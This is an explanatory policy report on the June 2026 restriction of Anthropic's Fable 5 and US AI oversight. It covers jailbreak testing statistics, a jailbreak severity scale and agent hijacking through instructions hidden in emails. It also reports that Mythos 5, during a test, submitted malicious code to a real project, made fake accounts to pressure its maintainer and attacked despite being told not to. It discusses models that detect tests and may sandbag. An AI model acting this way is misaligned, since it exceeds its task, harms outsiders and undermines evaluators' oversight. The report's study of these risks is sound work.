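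A universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of requests, is more dangerous than a narrow one because an attacker can use it at every stage of an attack. Testers who get past the safeguards on one request therefore need to check how many other requests the same technique works on.

When testers find no jailbreak, they can still estimate an upper bound on the success rate of attempts. If each attempt independently has the same probability p of getting past the safeguards, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of roughly 3/n. After 300 failed attempts, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 1%.

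The same rule applies to capability tests. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code, on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, but its true success rate on similar tasks could still be as high as about 7%.

An upper bound of 1% can still leave a substantial risk. If the true rate were 1%, someone making 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and a popular model handles far more than 100 requests.

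The larger difficulty is that real attackers adapt. They study each refusal, change their approach and build on whatever partly worked, so their hundredth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than their first. Trying 300 random keys in a lock doesn't show whether a locksmith could pick it. Once an attacker shares a jailbreak, others can use it without repeating the work of finding it.

CAISI compared fixed and adaptive attacks on a related weakness, agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that a model reads while working for someone else. None of 31 published hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, so a test using only those attacks would have given it a perfect score. CAISI then used an automated system that searches for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American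 closed ones.

A report on safeguards should therefore say who attacked them, for how long, with what access, and whether the attackers could learn from failed attempts. According to Anthropic, testers spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak before Fable 5's launch and found none. That is substantial evidence that the safeguards resist attack, but the rule of 3/n cannot be used to calculate a maximum failure rate from hours of adaptive work.

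### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it also published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, meant to give developers and governments a common way to describe these findings. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium) and CJS-3 (high) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating combines scores on four measures:

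- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 requires output at an expert's level, or help that greatly speeds up experts.
- **Breadth** is how many kinds of target or attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one flaw scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
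- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A public jailbreak gets full marks, and one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential gets zero.

The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level. Evaluators may raise it, for example if a narrow technique has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it. If capability gain is zero, they stop there and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.

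In a hypothetical case, somebody posts a short prompt online that makes a company's new model write working exploits for almost any kind of software. The prompt gets the maximum score for discoverability because it is public, for ease of weaponization because anyone can paste it in and use the results without further work, and for breadth because it works on so many targets.

The rating now depends on capability gain. If even experts could not produce such exploits with any other available tool, the prompt scores 4 on this measure and its total puts it at CJS-4. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a matching example, in which a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4. If free models already write the same exploits, capability gain is zero and the rating falls to CJS-0, even though the prompt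 and the model's replies are the same.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a notorious flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found it before then would have given attackers something new, but finding it today would not, because every scanner already detects it.

Anthropic wrote the scale with its Glasswing partners, several of which also build AI models, so these companies helped set the standard for judging their own failures. The rule about capability gain also suits Anthropic's position in the June dispute. If much weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, as Anthropic's later tests indicated, Amazon's finding would rate CJS-0.

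The developers' involvement does not make the measures wrong. Capability gain is the right measure when a government is deciding whether to withdraw one model and leave its competitors on sale. The rule against lowering a score also limits the most obvious kind of abuse.

The objection is stronger against how a company might apply the scale. Whoever chooses the tools a jailbreak is compared with can largely determine its rating, and a developer has an incentive to choose strong ones. Even a developer that scores honestly can count its competitors' models as available tools, so each new release makes other developers' jailbreaks look less severe while the total danger grows. The scale can help a government judge one jailbreak, but it is a poor guide to whether the industry's safeguards are good enough.

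### When a model recognises the test

Testers assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use, but this may be false if the model can tell it is being tested. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) examined this problem after one of its own tests went wrong.

UK AISI tested models with open internet access and some safety filters off to find out what they could do (*Incident Report*, 2026). In July 2026 it gave Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise under these conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI said no real-world harm resulted.

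*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which the institute published in October, investigated how far the problem extended. The researchers built 100 simulated hacking exercises in which a model could try to attack outsiders who had nothing to do with its task. They ran eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI through the exercises and read the models' written reasoning.

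| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
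| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's later models seem to behave far better than Mythos 5, but they also flagged a possible test much more often. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended, in only 2% of runs. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45% of the time. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the later models are safer or better at detecting tests.

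GPT-5.5's score of zero is also less reassuring than it looks. The model held back mostly because it expected practical obstacles to the attack, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might go ahead.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra produced text calling its tool results fabricated. If it concluded that no real person could be hurt, its score of 32% may overstate how often it would attack in real life. The researchers replied that the attacks were outside its instructions even in a simulation.

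Evaluators cannot solve the problem just by asking a model what it would do. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the original incident and added to Mythos 5's notes up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. The more evidence they added, the more often the model answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

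This study has limits as evidence. The researchers relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, which may not reveal why a model acted. They also worked for the institute that had left the internet connected, so they had some interest in focusing on the model's faults. But they wrote that evaluators must build test environments where a model cannot cause harm whatever it attempts, and the institute is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

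The study measured how models behave but did not test whether they hide their skills. A model that recognised a capability test could deliberately do badly, and the evaluator might mistake this for inability. In separate research on whether models sabotage safety work, UK AISI found that every model it tested could reliably distinguish the test scenarios from real use when prompted to do so.

Bad behaviour in a test is therefore stronger evidence than good behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model has written that it is in a simulation. A clean result is stronger evidence if evaluators also report how often the model suspected a test.

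### What a checkable government report contains

CAISI's 21-page report on GLM-5.2, published in July 2026, shows that a government can publish a good deal about a model's dangers without publishing a method of attack. Several features let an outsider judge how far to trust it:

- CAISI describes each test, how it scored the answers, and whether the test is public or private. It gives error bars with its main results.
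- It identifies the exact version of the model, the hardware and the settings. It also reproduced two of the developer's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly.
- It says when safeguards were on. It turned off the American models' outer layer of filters to measure what they could do, then tested safeguards on the versions available to the public.
- It sets the developer's claims beside its own findings. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but on an unpublished programming test CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

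Since GLM-5.2 is open-weight, anyone with enough computing power can rerun the public tests. Readers can also spot unexplained discrepancies in the published results. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, but the joint British and American assessment later that month scored it at 24%. Chance or a change in the set-up might account for the difference. CAISI's report is dated 8 July but includes a stock-market value for 17 July, so CAISI seems to have revised it without marking the change. Such details could matter when a report supports a restriction, because a court may ask what the agency knew on the day it acted.

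The report has weaknesses as a guide to risk. It tested safeguards with only 30 hacking requests, so even a model that refused them all might comply with up to 10% of similar ones. Outsiders cannot rerun the private tests, although publishing the questions would spoil the tests and might help attackers. The report also has no section on whether GLM-5.2 detected that CAISI was testing it.

Official guidance on how to write such reports is still being developed. In early 2026 CAISI asked for comments, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, on NIST AI 800-2, a draft meant to make evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible. A valid test measures what it is meant to measure, and a reproducible one gives similar results when someone else runs it. CAISI intends the practices to be voluntary and wrote that consistent ones were "only beginning to emerge". In August NIST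 released another draft, a four-stage method for organisations that want to design their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

There is less guidance on the questions that mattered most in June. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing bodies, does not cover adversarial testing of safeguards or the interpretation of results. The dispute over Fable 5 was about a jailbreak and what it meant, so officials who followed the document closely would still have had to work that out themselves.

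## How strong should the evidence be before a model is restricted?

The strength of evidence needed depends on how much harm would come from leaving a dangerous model on sale and how much from restricting a safe one. The greater the first harm is compared with the second, the weaker the evidence officials need before they act.

### The error-cost threshold

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, H the harm from leaving a dangerous model available, and C the cost of restricting a safe one. Leaving the model on sale has an expected cost of p × H. Restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, since the restriction is a mistake only if the model is safe. Restriction is the better choice when:

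p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + H)

Suppose the harm from restricting a safe model (C) is 1 and the harm from leaving a dangerous model unrestricted (H) is 9. The threshold is then C/(C+H), or 1/10, so a 10% chance that the model is dangerous justifies restricting it. An official who waited until the chance exceeded 50% would be treating the two mistakes as equally bad. Criminal courts require a probability of guilt well above 50% because they regard convicting an innocent person as far worse than acquitting a guilty one.

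H should include only the harm that the restriction would prevent. If attackers could do nine tenths of the damage with other models, H falls from 9 to 0.9 and the threshold rises to 1/1.9, or about 53%. The government would then need to show that danger is more likely than not, even though the model and its test results are the same.

Much of the June dispute was about H. Anthropic argued that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, which would make H small. Officials argued that the bypass gave access to abilities that no other model on the market had, which would make H large. Both sides could accept the formula and still disagree about the order.

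C includes losses to defenders as well as the developer's lost sales. The security experts who asked the government to lift the controls warned that it was taking the best tools away from defenders, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. If defenders' losses double C from 1 to 2 while H stays at 9, the threshold rises from 10% to 18%.

The formula depends on H and C, which nobody can measure well for a new model. If H could plausibly be anything from 1 to 99 times C, the threshold could be anywhere from 50% down to 1%. The calculation is therefore more useful for identifying where people disagree than for deciding what an official should do.

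It also offers only two choices. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), Ben Hayum's analysis for the Washington defence think tank CNAS, lists measures short of a shutdown, such as patching the jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more broadly and giving access only to people who have proved their identity.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, with C at 1 and H at 9. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 1.8, and a full restriction has an expected loss of 0.8. If identity checks impose a loss of 0.1 whether or not the model is dangerous, and prevent eight ninths of the harm, their expected loss is 0.3. The evidence can therefore meet the threshold for a full restriction even when a lesser measure would be better.

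The formula also leaves out each decision's effect on later ones. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the June order could make AI companies less open with the government about their models, Nolan reported. If companies stop reporting weaknesses because a report can lead to a shutdown, officials will have worse evidence for later decisions.

Finally, weighing harms against benefits does not settle what a government owes the people who are harmed. A company may have a right to see the evidence and respond to it even when the benefits of a restriction outweigh the harms.

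### Why a short order needs less proof

A short-term order can rest on weaker evidence because it gives the government time to collect better evidence. If a week of testing is likely to show whether a reported jailbreak is serious, the government risks a week of unnecessary disruption to avoid harm it may be unable to undo. For example, an attacker who has copied a working exploit still has it after the developer repairs the model.

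A restriction becomes harder to justify as the weeks pass. Many customers can postpone their work at first, but later they move to competitors or abandon projects. Meanwhile, defenders repair their systems and other developers release comparable models, so keeping one model off the market prevents less harm.

Suppose that in the first month of an order C is 1 and H is 9, which gives the familiar threshold of 10%. By the sixth month, C might be 2 and H only 3 for a further month's restriction, which would raise the threshold for extending the order to 40%. These numbers are invented, but the threshold rises whenever the costs of a restriction build up and its benefits fade.

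The estimate of p should change too. If government experts have studied a model for months and found nothing worse than the original report, the model is probably less dangerous than they first feared. An official who wants to extend an order should therefore have to offer new evidence, or explain why testing could not yet have produced any.

Lutnick's order had no such schedule. It applied "until further notice", according to the copy of his letter described by News Times. But an official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national-security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. That is a good argument for a short order, because the model would be less dangerous after that point. Sacks gave a different end point, fixing the jailbreak. Anthropic could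 work on a fix but couldn't control how quickly the government strengthened its systems.

The order lasted 18 days, but nobody outside the government could have known on 12 June how long it would last. When Lutnick lifted it, he wrote that his department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). A broken promise to share threat reports might give officials less reason to trust Anthropic's safeguards, but it would not by itself show that a model was dangerous.

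The effects of a short order are also harder to reverse than they appear. Nolan reported that Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 when it went offline. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that such episodes may push other countries towards open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Customers who switch may not return when the order ends. The first day of a shutdown can therefore do more harm than the second, so even a brief order needs some real evidence.

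### Who has to prove what in other industries?

American law usually places the burden of proof on the developer before a risky product goes on sale and on the government afterwards.

| Decision | Who must make the case | Legal test |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a new medicine | Developer | Adequate tests show that it is safe, and "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies shows that it works |
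| Certify a new aircraft design | Manufacturer | The design meets published standards and has no feature that makes it unsafe |
| Order repairs to aircraft in service | Government | An unsafe condition exists and is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design |
| Order a car recall | Government | The car fails a safety standard or has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety |
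| Stop the distribution of a medical device | Government | There is a reasonable probability that it would cause serious harm or death |

Drug law shows how much the burden of proof matters. Under a 1938 statute, a company could generally start selling a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within a set time. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress required companies to get the FDA's approval first. Since then, silence or doubt at the agency has kept a drug off the market instead of favouring the company.

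The FDA approves cancer drugs with severe side effects if the benefits outweigh them, so a company does not have to prove that its drug is harmless. An equivalent rule for AI would weigh a model's benefits to its users, including defenders, against the misuse that its safeguards fail to stop.

Aircraft makers face a more exact test. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects any failure that would probably destroy a large airliner to have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can estimate this probability from the failure rates of parts and the number of parts that would have to fail together. Nobody can estimate the probability of a jailbreak this way, because attackers search for the weakest point and tell each other when they find it.

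Once a product is on sale, people rely on it, and the government normally has to justify taking it away, which can be hard. In 1983 the US government sued General Motors to force a recall of about 1.1 million cars, claiming that their rear brakes tended to lock. It lost at trial in 1987. Most recalls are voluntary, partly because neither side wants a lawsuit like this.

Congress has also let officials act quickly on limited evidence in emergencies, because a fuller examination follows. When the FDA orders a company to stop distributing a medical device, it must offer an informal hearing within ten days, and only then can it turn the order into a recall. The health secretary can suspend approval of a medicine at once if it is an "imminent hazard" to public health, but must offer the company a prompt hearing. In 1977 the secretary used this power against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could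 cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. The FDA permanently withdrew the drug's approval the following year.

The June order combined the harder parts of both arrangements for Anthropic. Fable 5 was already on sale, but Anthropic needed a licence to keep serving foreigners, so it bore the burden of proof, as a drug developer does when seeking approval. A drug developer, however, can look up what it has to show. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and accountability gaps in Trump's new AI executive order* points out that government evaluations of drugs and vehicles involve some mix of published criteria, public comment and records that courts and independent experts can eventually review.

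There is a good case for requiring AI developers to produce the evidence before release, because they have the model, the staff who understand it and the money for testing, and few people depend on the product yet. The case is strongest for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

But a burden of proof before release makes sense only if developers can meet it. Developers cannot prove that a model has no jailbreaks, but they can show how long skilled testers attacked its safeguards and what the testers obtained. RUSI warns that pre-release tests are insufficient on their own, partly because many use harmless substitutes for real attacks. If regulators demanded proof only before release, they could easily mistake a pass for an assurance that the model is safe.

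After a model is released, the government should normally have the burden of justifying its withdrawal. It can require the developer to hand over logs and test results, but the model should stay on sale if the evidence is still too weak after an emergency order expires.

### Does waiting for evidence make regulation better?

Officials often have to decide before good evidence exists. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with advice from experts nominated by some 30 countries, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Measures based on limited evidence may prove unnecessary or ineffective. But if governments wait for stronger evidence, a sudden jump in AI's abilities could leave society unprepared or make some harms impossible to prevent.

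Aviation has far more data, but its regulators faced the same dilemma over the Boeing 737 MAX. After the aircraft's second crash in five months, in March 2019, China and the European Union grounded it, while the FAA said its review had found no basis for doing so. The FAA grounded it a day later, when new evidence linked the two crashes. Investigators later confirmed that the same flight-control system had contributed to both. The regulators who acted earlier because the crashes looked similar were right, but if the second crash had had an unrelated cause, they would have stranded passengers needlessly.

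In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that demands for strong evidence can become a way to delay regulation. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil-fuel companies in the 1980s called for more research when they wanted to prevent action. The authors also consider the evidence about AI lopsided, because companies choose what to disclose, some harms are much easier to measure than others, and unprecedented dangers have no record to study.

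Their historical examples are powerful but selective, since smoking and climate change turned out to be real dangers. A critic could point to OpenAI's language model GPT-2. In 2019 OpenAI released it in stages because the company feared that people would use it for disinformation. By November the company had found no strong evidence of misuse and published the full version. The fear was exaggerated for that model, but the precaution was temporary and had few drawbacks, so the mistake was easy to correct.

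Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell propose 15 regulatory goals, such as model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. They do not conclude that governments should ban models on suspicion, and most of their goals would help governments learn about risks without stopping anyone from selling a model.

Rishi Bommasani, Sanjeev Arora, Jennifer Chayes and colleagues make a similar proposal in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025). They give existing evidence more weight in deciding what to regulate, but argue that policy should also produce evidence. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release, and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith.

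The two papers differ more in emphasis than in what they recommend. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell worry most that governments will wait too long, whereas Bommasani and colleagues want regulators to focus on the risks a new technology adds. Both would have governments gather information early, which is much less burdensome than a ban.

In June the government used a severe measure before it had published any evidence, and the ban on foreign access shut out British testers. An order designed to produce evidence would have exempted such testers and specified what they should investigate.

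### The Federation of American Scientists' proposals

More evidence helps only if someone competent checks it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026), Mingyan Liu criticises Executive Order 14409 because the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model, one whose hacking abilities pass a classified threshold, and decides which models meet it. This arrangement leaves no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake.

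Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as independent assessors. These private, non-profit organisations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, do long-term work for a government sponsor. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and contracts with the department. Because their agreements restrict outside work, they do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services.

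Liu's other proposal concerns trusted partners, the organisations that get access to a covered model before its general release. The order gives no public criteria for choosing them. She wants NIST, after consulting the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, to publish criteria based on what an organisation does.

An independent assessor could have helped in June by checking whether Amazon's method gave access to abilities that other models lacked. It would have needed to finish within days, and Liu concedes that another layer of assessment takes time and money. The larger weakness is that the proposed centres are independent of AI companies but rely on the government for work. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon, so it might reasonably have doubted an assessor that the Pentagon sponsored. Liu's proposal would improve the quality of the evidence, but it leaves open how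 strong that evidence must be before a government restricts a model.

### Would the June standard have halted new models?

Anthropic wrote on 12 June that applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That depends on what the standard was, and the government has not published one.

If a single narrow jailbreak is enough to restrict a model, Anthropic is right. Hayum writes that all models are vulnerable in principle, because the boundary between the requests a model refuses and those it accepts is never perfect. In April, Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, and the US government did not restrict that model. According to the document Anthropic published about Fable 5, the institute also found a jailbreak for that model within hours. A rule against any jailbreak would therefore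 have kept Fable 5 off the market from the start.

A finding that testers could make about almost any model is also little help in identifying the dangerous ones. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and that testers would find narrow jailbreaks in every dangerous model and in nine out of ten safe ones. Finding one raises the probability that the model is dangerous only to 11%. But suppose testers find a jailbreak that unlocks abilities unavailable elsewhere, which they would find in half of dangerous models and only one in 50 safe ones. The probability then rises to about 74%.

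Officials described a narrower standard. According to Nolan, one said that any future model above Mythos's level would have to go through the government before release. Most new models could still go on sale. But Mythos's level is fixed and other developers are catching up, so the rule would gradually cover every leading model. If a narrow jailbreak were still enough to restrict a model above that level, Anthropic's prediction would eventually come true for frontier models.

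The standard could also depend on the developer's conduct. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a senior official said that Anthropic had not taken the request to fix the problem seriously enough. A source close to the company disputed this. A rule that punished only a refusal to repair a serious flaw would not halt new releases, but it would require a reliable record of what the government had asked for and how long the developer had to respond.

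The government's later decisions count against the broadest reading. It let Fable 5 return on 1 July, although Anthropic still expected people to find more jailbreaks, so officials had evidently accepted some remaining risk. According to Sobhan, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners on 26 June at the government's request. This delayed a full release but did not prevent one. Anthropic's warning is therefore a sound objection to treating any jailbreak as sufficient evidence, though it did not accurately predict what the government would do.

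### The government's reply

The government's best argument is that it cannot wait for full proof of a credible and severe danger. If leaving a dangerous model unrestricted would do 99 times as much harm as restricting a safe one, a 1% chance of danger justifies a restriction. Tom's Hardware reported that Sacks argued a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon can hardly be anything but serious. According to The Decoder, Amodei himself said in 2023 that a jailbreak "could be life or death" in areas such as biology.

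Officials also say they tried milder measures first. One told Politico that the controls were "a last resort", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. If Amazon and five other companies had really unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities, as Fox Business reported, that would have justified a short emergency order under almost any reasonable standard of evidence.

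This argument justifies acting before the evidence is complete, but it requires some evidence that the danger is credible. Otherwise an official could justify any restriction by imagining a large enough disaster. Even an honest official who restricts models that each have a 1% chance of being dangerous will restrict about 99 safe models for each dangerous one. A government that uses such a low threshold therefore needs to find its mistakes quickly.

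According to Dawn, Lutnick's letter called the danger an "unacceptable risk", which is a judgement about both how likely harm is and how bad the harm would be. The need for speed can explain why the government could not fully support either judgement on 12 June. It became a weaker excuse with each day that officials had the model and Amazon's report and could ask Anthropic's engineers to help with testing.

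## How does the voluntary US system work, and can firms refuse?

No federal statute requires an American developer to show the government a model before releasing it, and Executive Order 14409 expressly avoids creating such a duty. Refusing still looks risky. Ten days after President Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models, and two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of a new model at officials' request. The government has not published the rules of its voluntary system, so outsiders can't easily tell a request from an instruction.

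### What the order provides

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to set up a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for developers. According to the Federal Register text, the benchmarks measure only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that could help someone design a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the system.

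The NSA's director decides which models count as covered frontier models, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company has no guarantee of learning how its model scored or how close it came to the threshold.

The framework is supposed to let a developer do three things:

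1. Ask the government, while a model is still in development, whether it is a covered frontier model.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
3. Work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30-day limit applies only to the period before the partners get access, so it protects developers less than it seems to. Suppose a company hands over a model on 1 March and its partners receive it on 31 March. If officials then ask for two more months so that the partners can repair their software, the company may refuse, but the order sets no date by which the review should have ended.

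The order requires safeguards for a developer's trade secrets, including nondisclosure rules and protection against leaks by insiders. But the Congressional Research Service pointed out that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models could attract attackers, and that participating companies may face more probing questions about their models' design and training data.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of new models. It limits only what officials can do under section 3. Section 5 preserves the powers agencies have under other laws, so Lutnick did not breach the order when he used export controls against Anthropic.

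Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. A company that officials kept waiting for 45 days could not sue to enforce the 30-day limit, and a hospital could not sue to find out why it was not a trusted partner. Most executive orders contain a similar clause, but it matters more here because developers have no statute to rely on instead.

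### The order Trump postponed

Trump had planned to sign a similar order on 21 May but called off the ceremony that day, saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China and other countries, according to binarybreakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). He signed the revised version less than two weeks later, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*.

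The main reported difference is the length of the review. The government had considered a 90-day review, and the final order cut it to 30 days, according to an analysis on Mondaq. For a developer that releases a new model every few months, 90 days could take up most of the time its product is the best available.

The Congressional Research Service warned that the shorter review window might not give testers enough time to identify some risks. It also saw potential gaps if major developers declined to take part or if the definition of a covered model was too narrow.

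### The release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's Fable 5 was still offline. It showed officials its plans and what the model could do, and they asked it to begin with a small group. On 26 June, OpenAI announced a limited preview for "trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government", in a statement quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

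OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" in a post the same day. He wrote that the company had planned an open launch and was working with the government to reach general availability as fast as it could.

On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. By then the limited preview had lasted 12 days. The government does not seem to have explained publicly what it tested in that time, what it found, or why it now accepted a broad launch.

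Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list of partners. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the names. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) described the partners as vetted by the federal government, and PYMNTS reported that the administration had approved them. This matters because a company that only shares its customers' names with officials can still serve those customers if officials object.

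Government records suggest that officials did approve partners, at least for some models. In October the government described 28 records as messages to AI companies identifying partners it had cleared for early access to a covered model, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The earliest is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's announcement. It could equally concern GPT-5.6 or Mythos 5, which Lutnick allowed back for a list of organisations on 26 June. The latest is dated 17 September, so the practice continued after the June emergency.

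The government justified withholding these messages partly by saying that the partners came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. This suggests that, in practice, joint selection means a developer proposes customers and officials decide which to clear.

The request to OpenAI went beyond the order in two ways. Officials made it five weeks before the framework was due, so they were restricting a release under a procedure they had not finished writing. And section 3 provides for early access by partners but includes no step for the government to approve a general release.

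The request may still have been sensible. If GPT-5.6 was much better than earlier models at finding software flaws, a 12-day head start would have let some defenders fix flaws before attackers could use the model. The delay was also far shorter than the 90 days in the earlier plan. But without published findings, nobody outside the government and OpenAI can judge whether the delay made anyone safer.

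### The unpublished framework

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was finished but would not describe it. The official said that something being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which cites Axios. The next day, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met officials in Washington to review the document, Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune.

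Officials defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying the document was still evolving, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). One good argument for hiding the benchmarks is that a developer that knew the exact threshold could adjust a model to score just below it, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which abilities the NSA fears most.

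That argument does not apply to the procedure. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". A company could learn how long a review lasts, who conducts it and how to contest the result without learning anything about how to attack a network.

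On 9 September, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a coalition of AI policy advocates, asked Trump to publish the framework. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, listed some of the resulting uncertainties in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). They include which models the framework covers and who has been allowed to read it.

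CAISI has also told the public little about its tests of American models, which are the ones most Americans use. The detailed reports it issued in July, after the reported order to stop publishing, covered the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

#### The lawsuit for the records

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles anyone to federal records unless an exemption applies. On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security.

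The group asked for the framework's text, the terms on which companies take part, the participants' identities and the legal authority for the system. It said it was not seeking the classified benchmarks or thresholds. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for reports of software flaws that the White House launched in July under another part of the order.

Protect Democracy asked the court for a preliminary injunction to speed up the release of the records, arguing that they would be outdated within weeks as companies launched new models. The group narrowed its request in mid-September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the two sides reached an agreement that month, but that the government then declined to produce key documents.

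In a letter of 30 October, the government withheld in full all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny, which read the letter and the accompanying index. The records include a seven-page document dated 31 July, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

Two of the government's grounds for withholding the framework look open to challenge. The first is the national-security exemption, which applies only to properly classified material. In August an official referred to the framework as unclassified. The official's statement and the government's use of the exemption could both be correct if only part of the document is classified, or if the government classified it later, which federal rules have long allowed under certain conditions. But if only part is classified, the government would normally have to release the rest.

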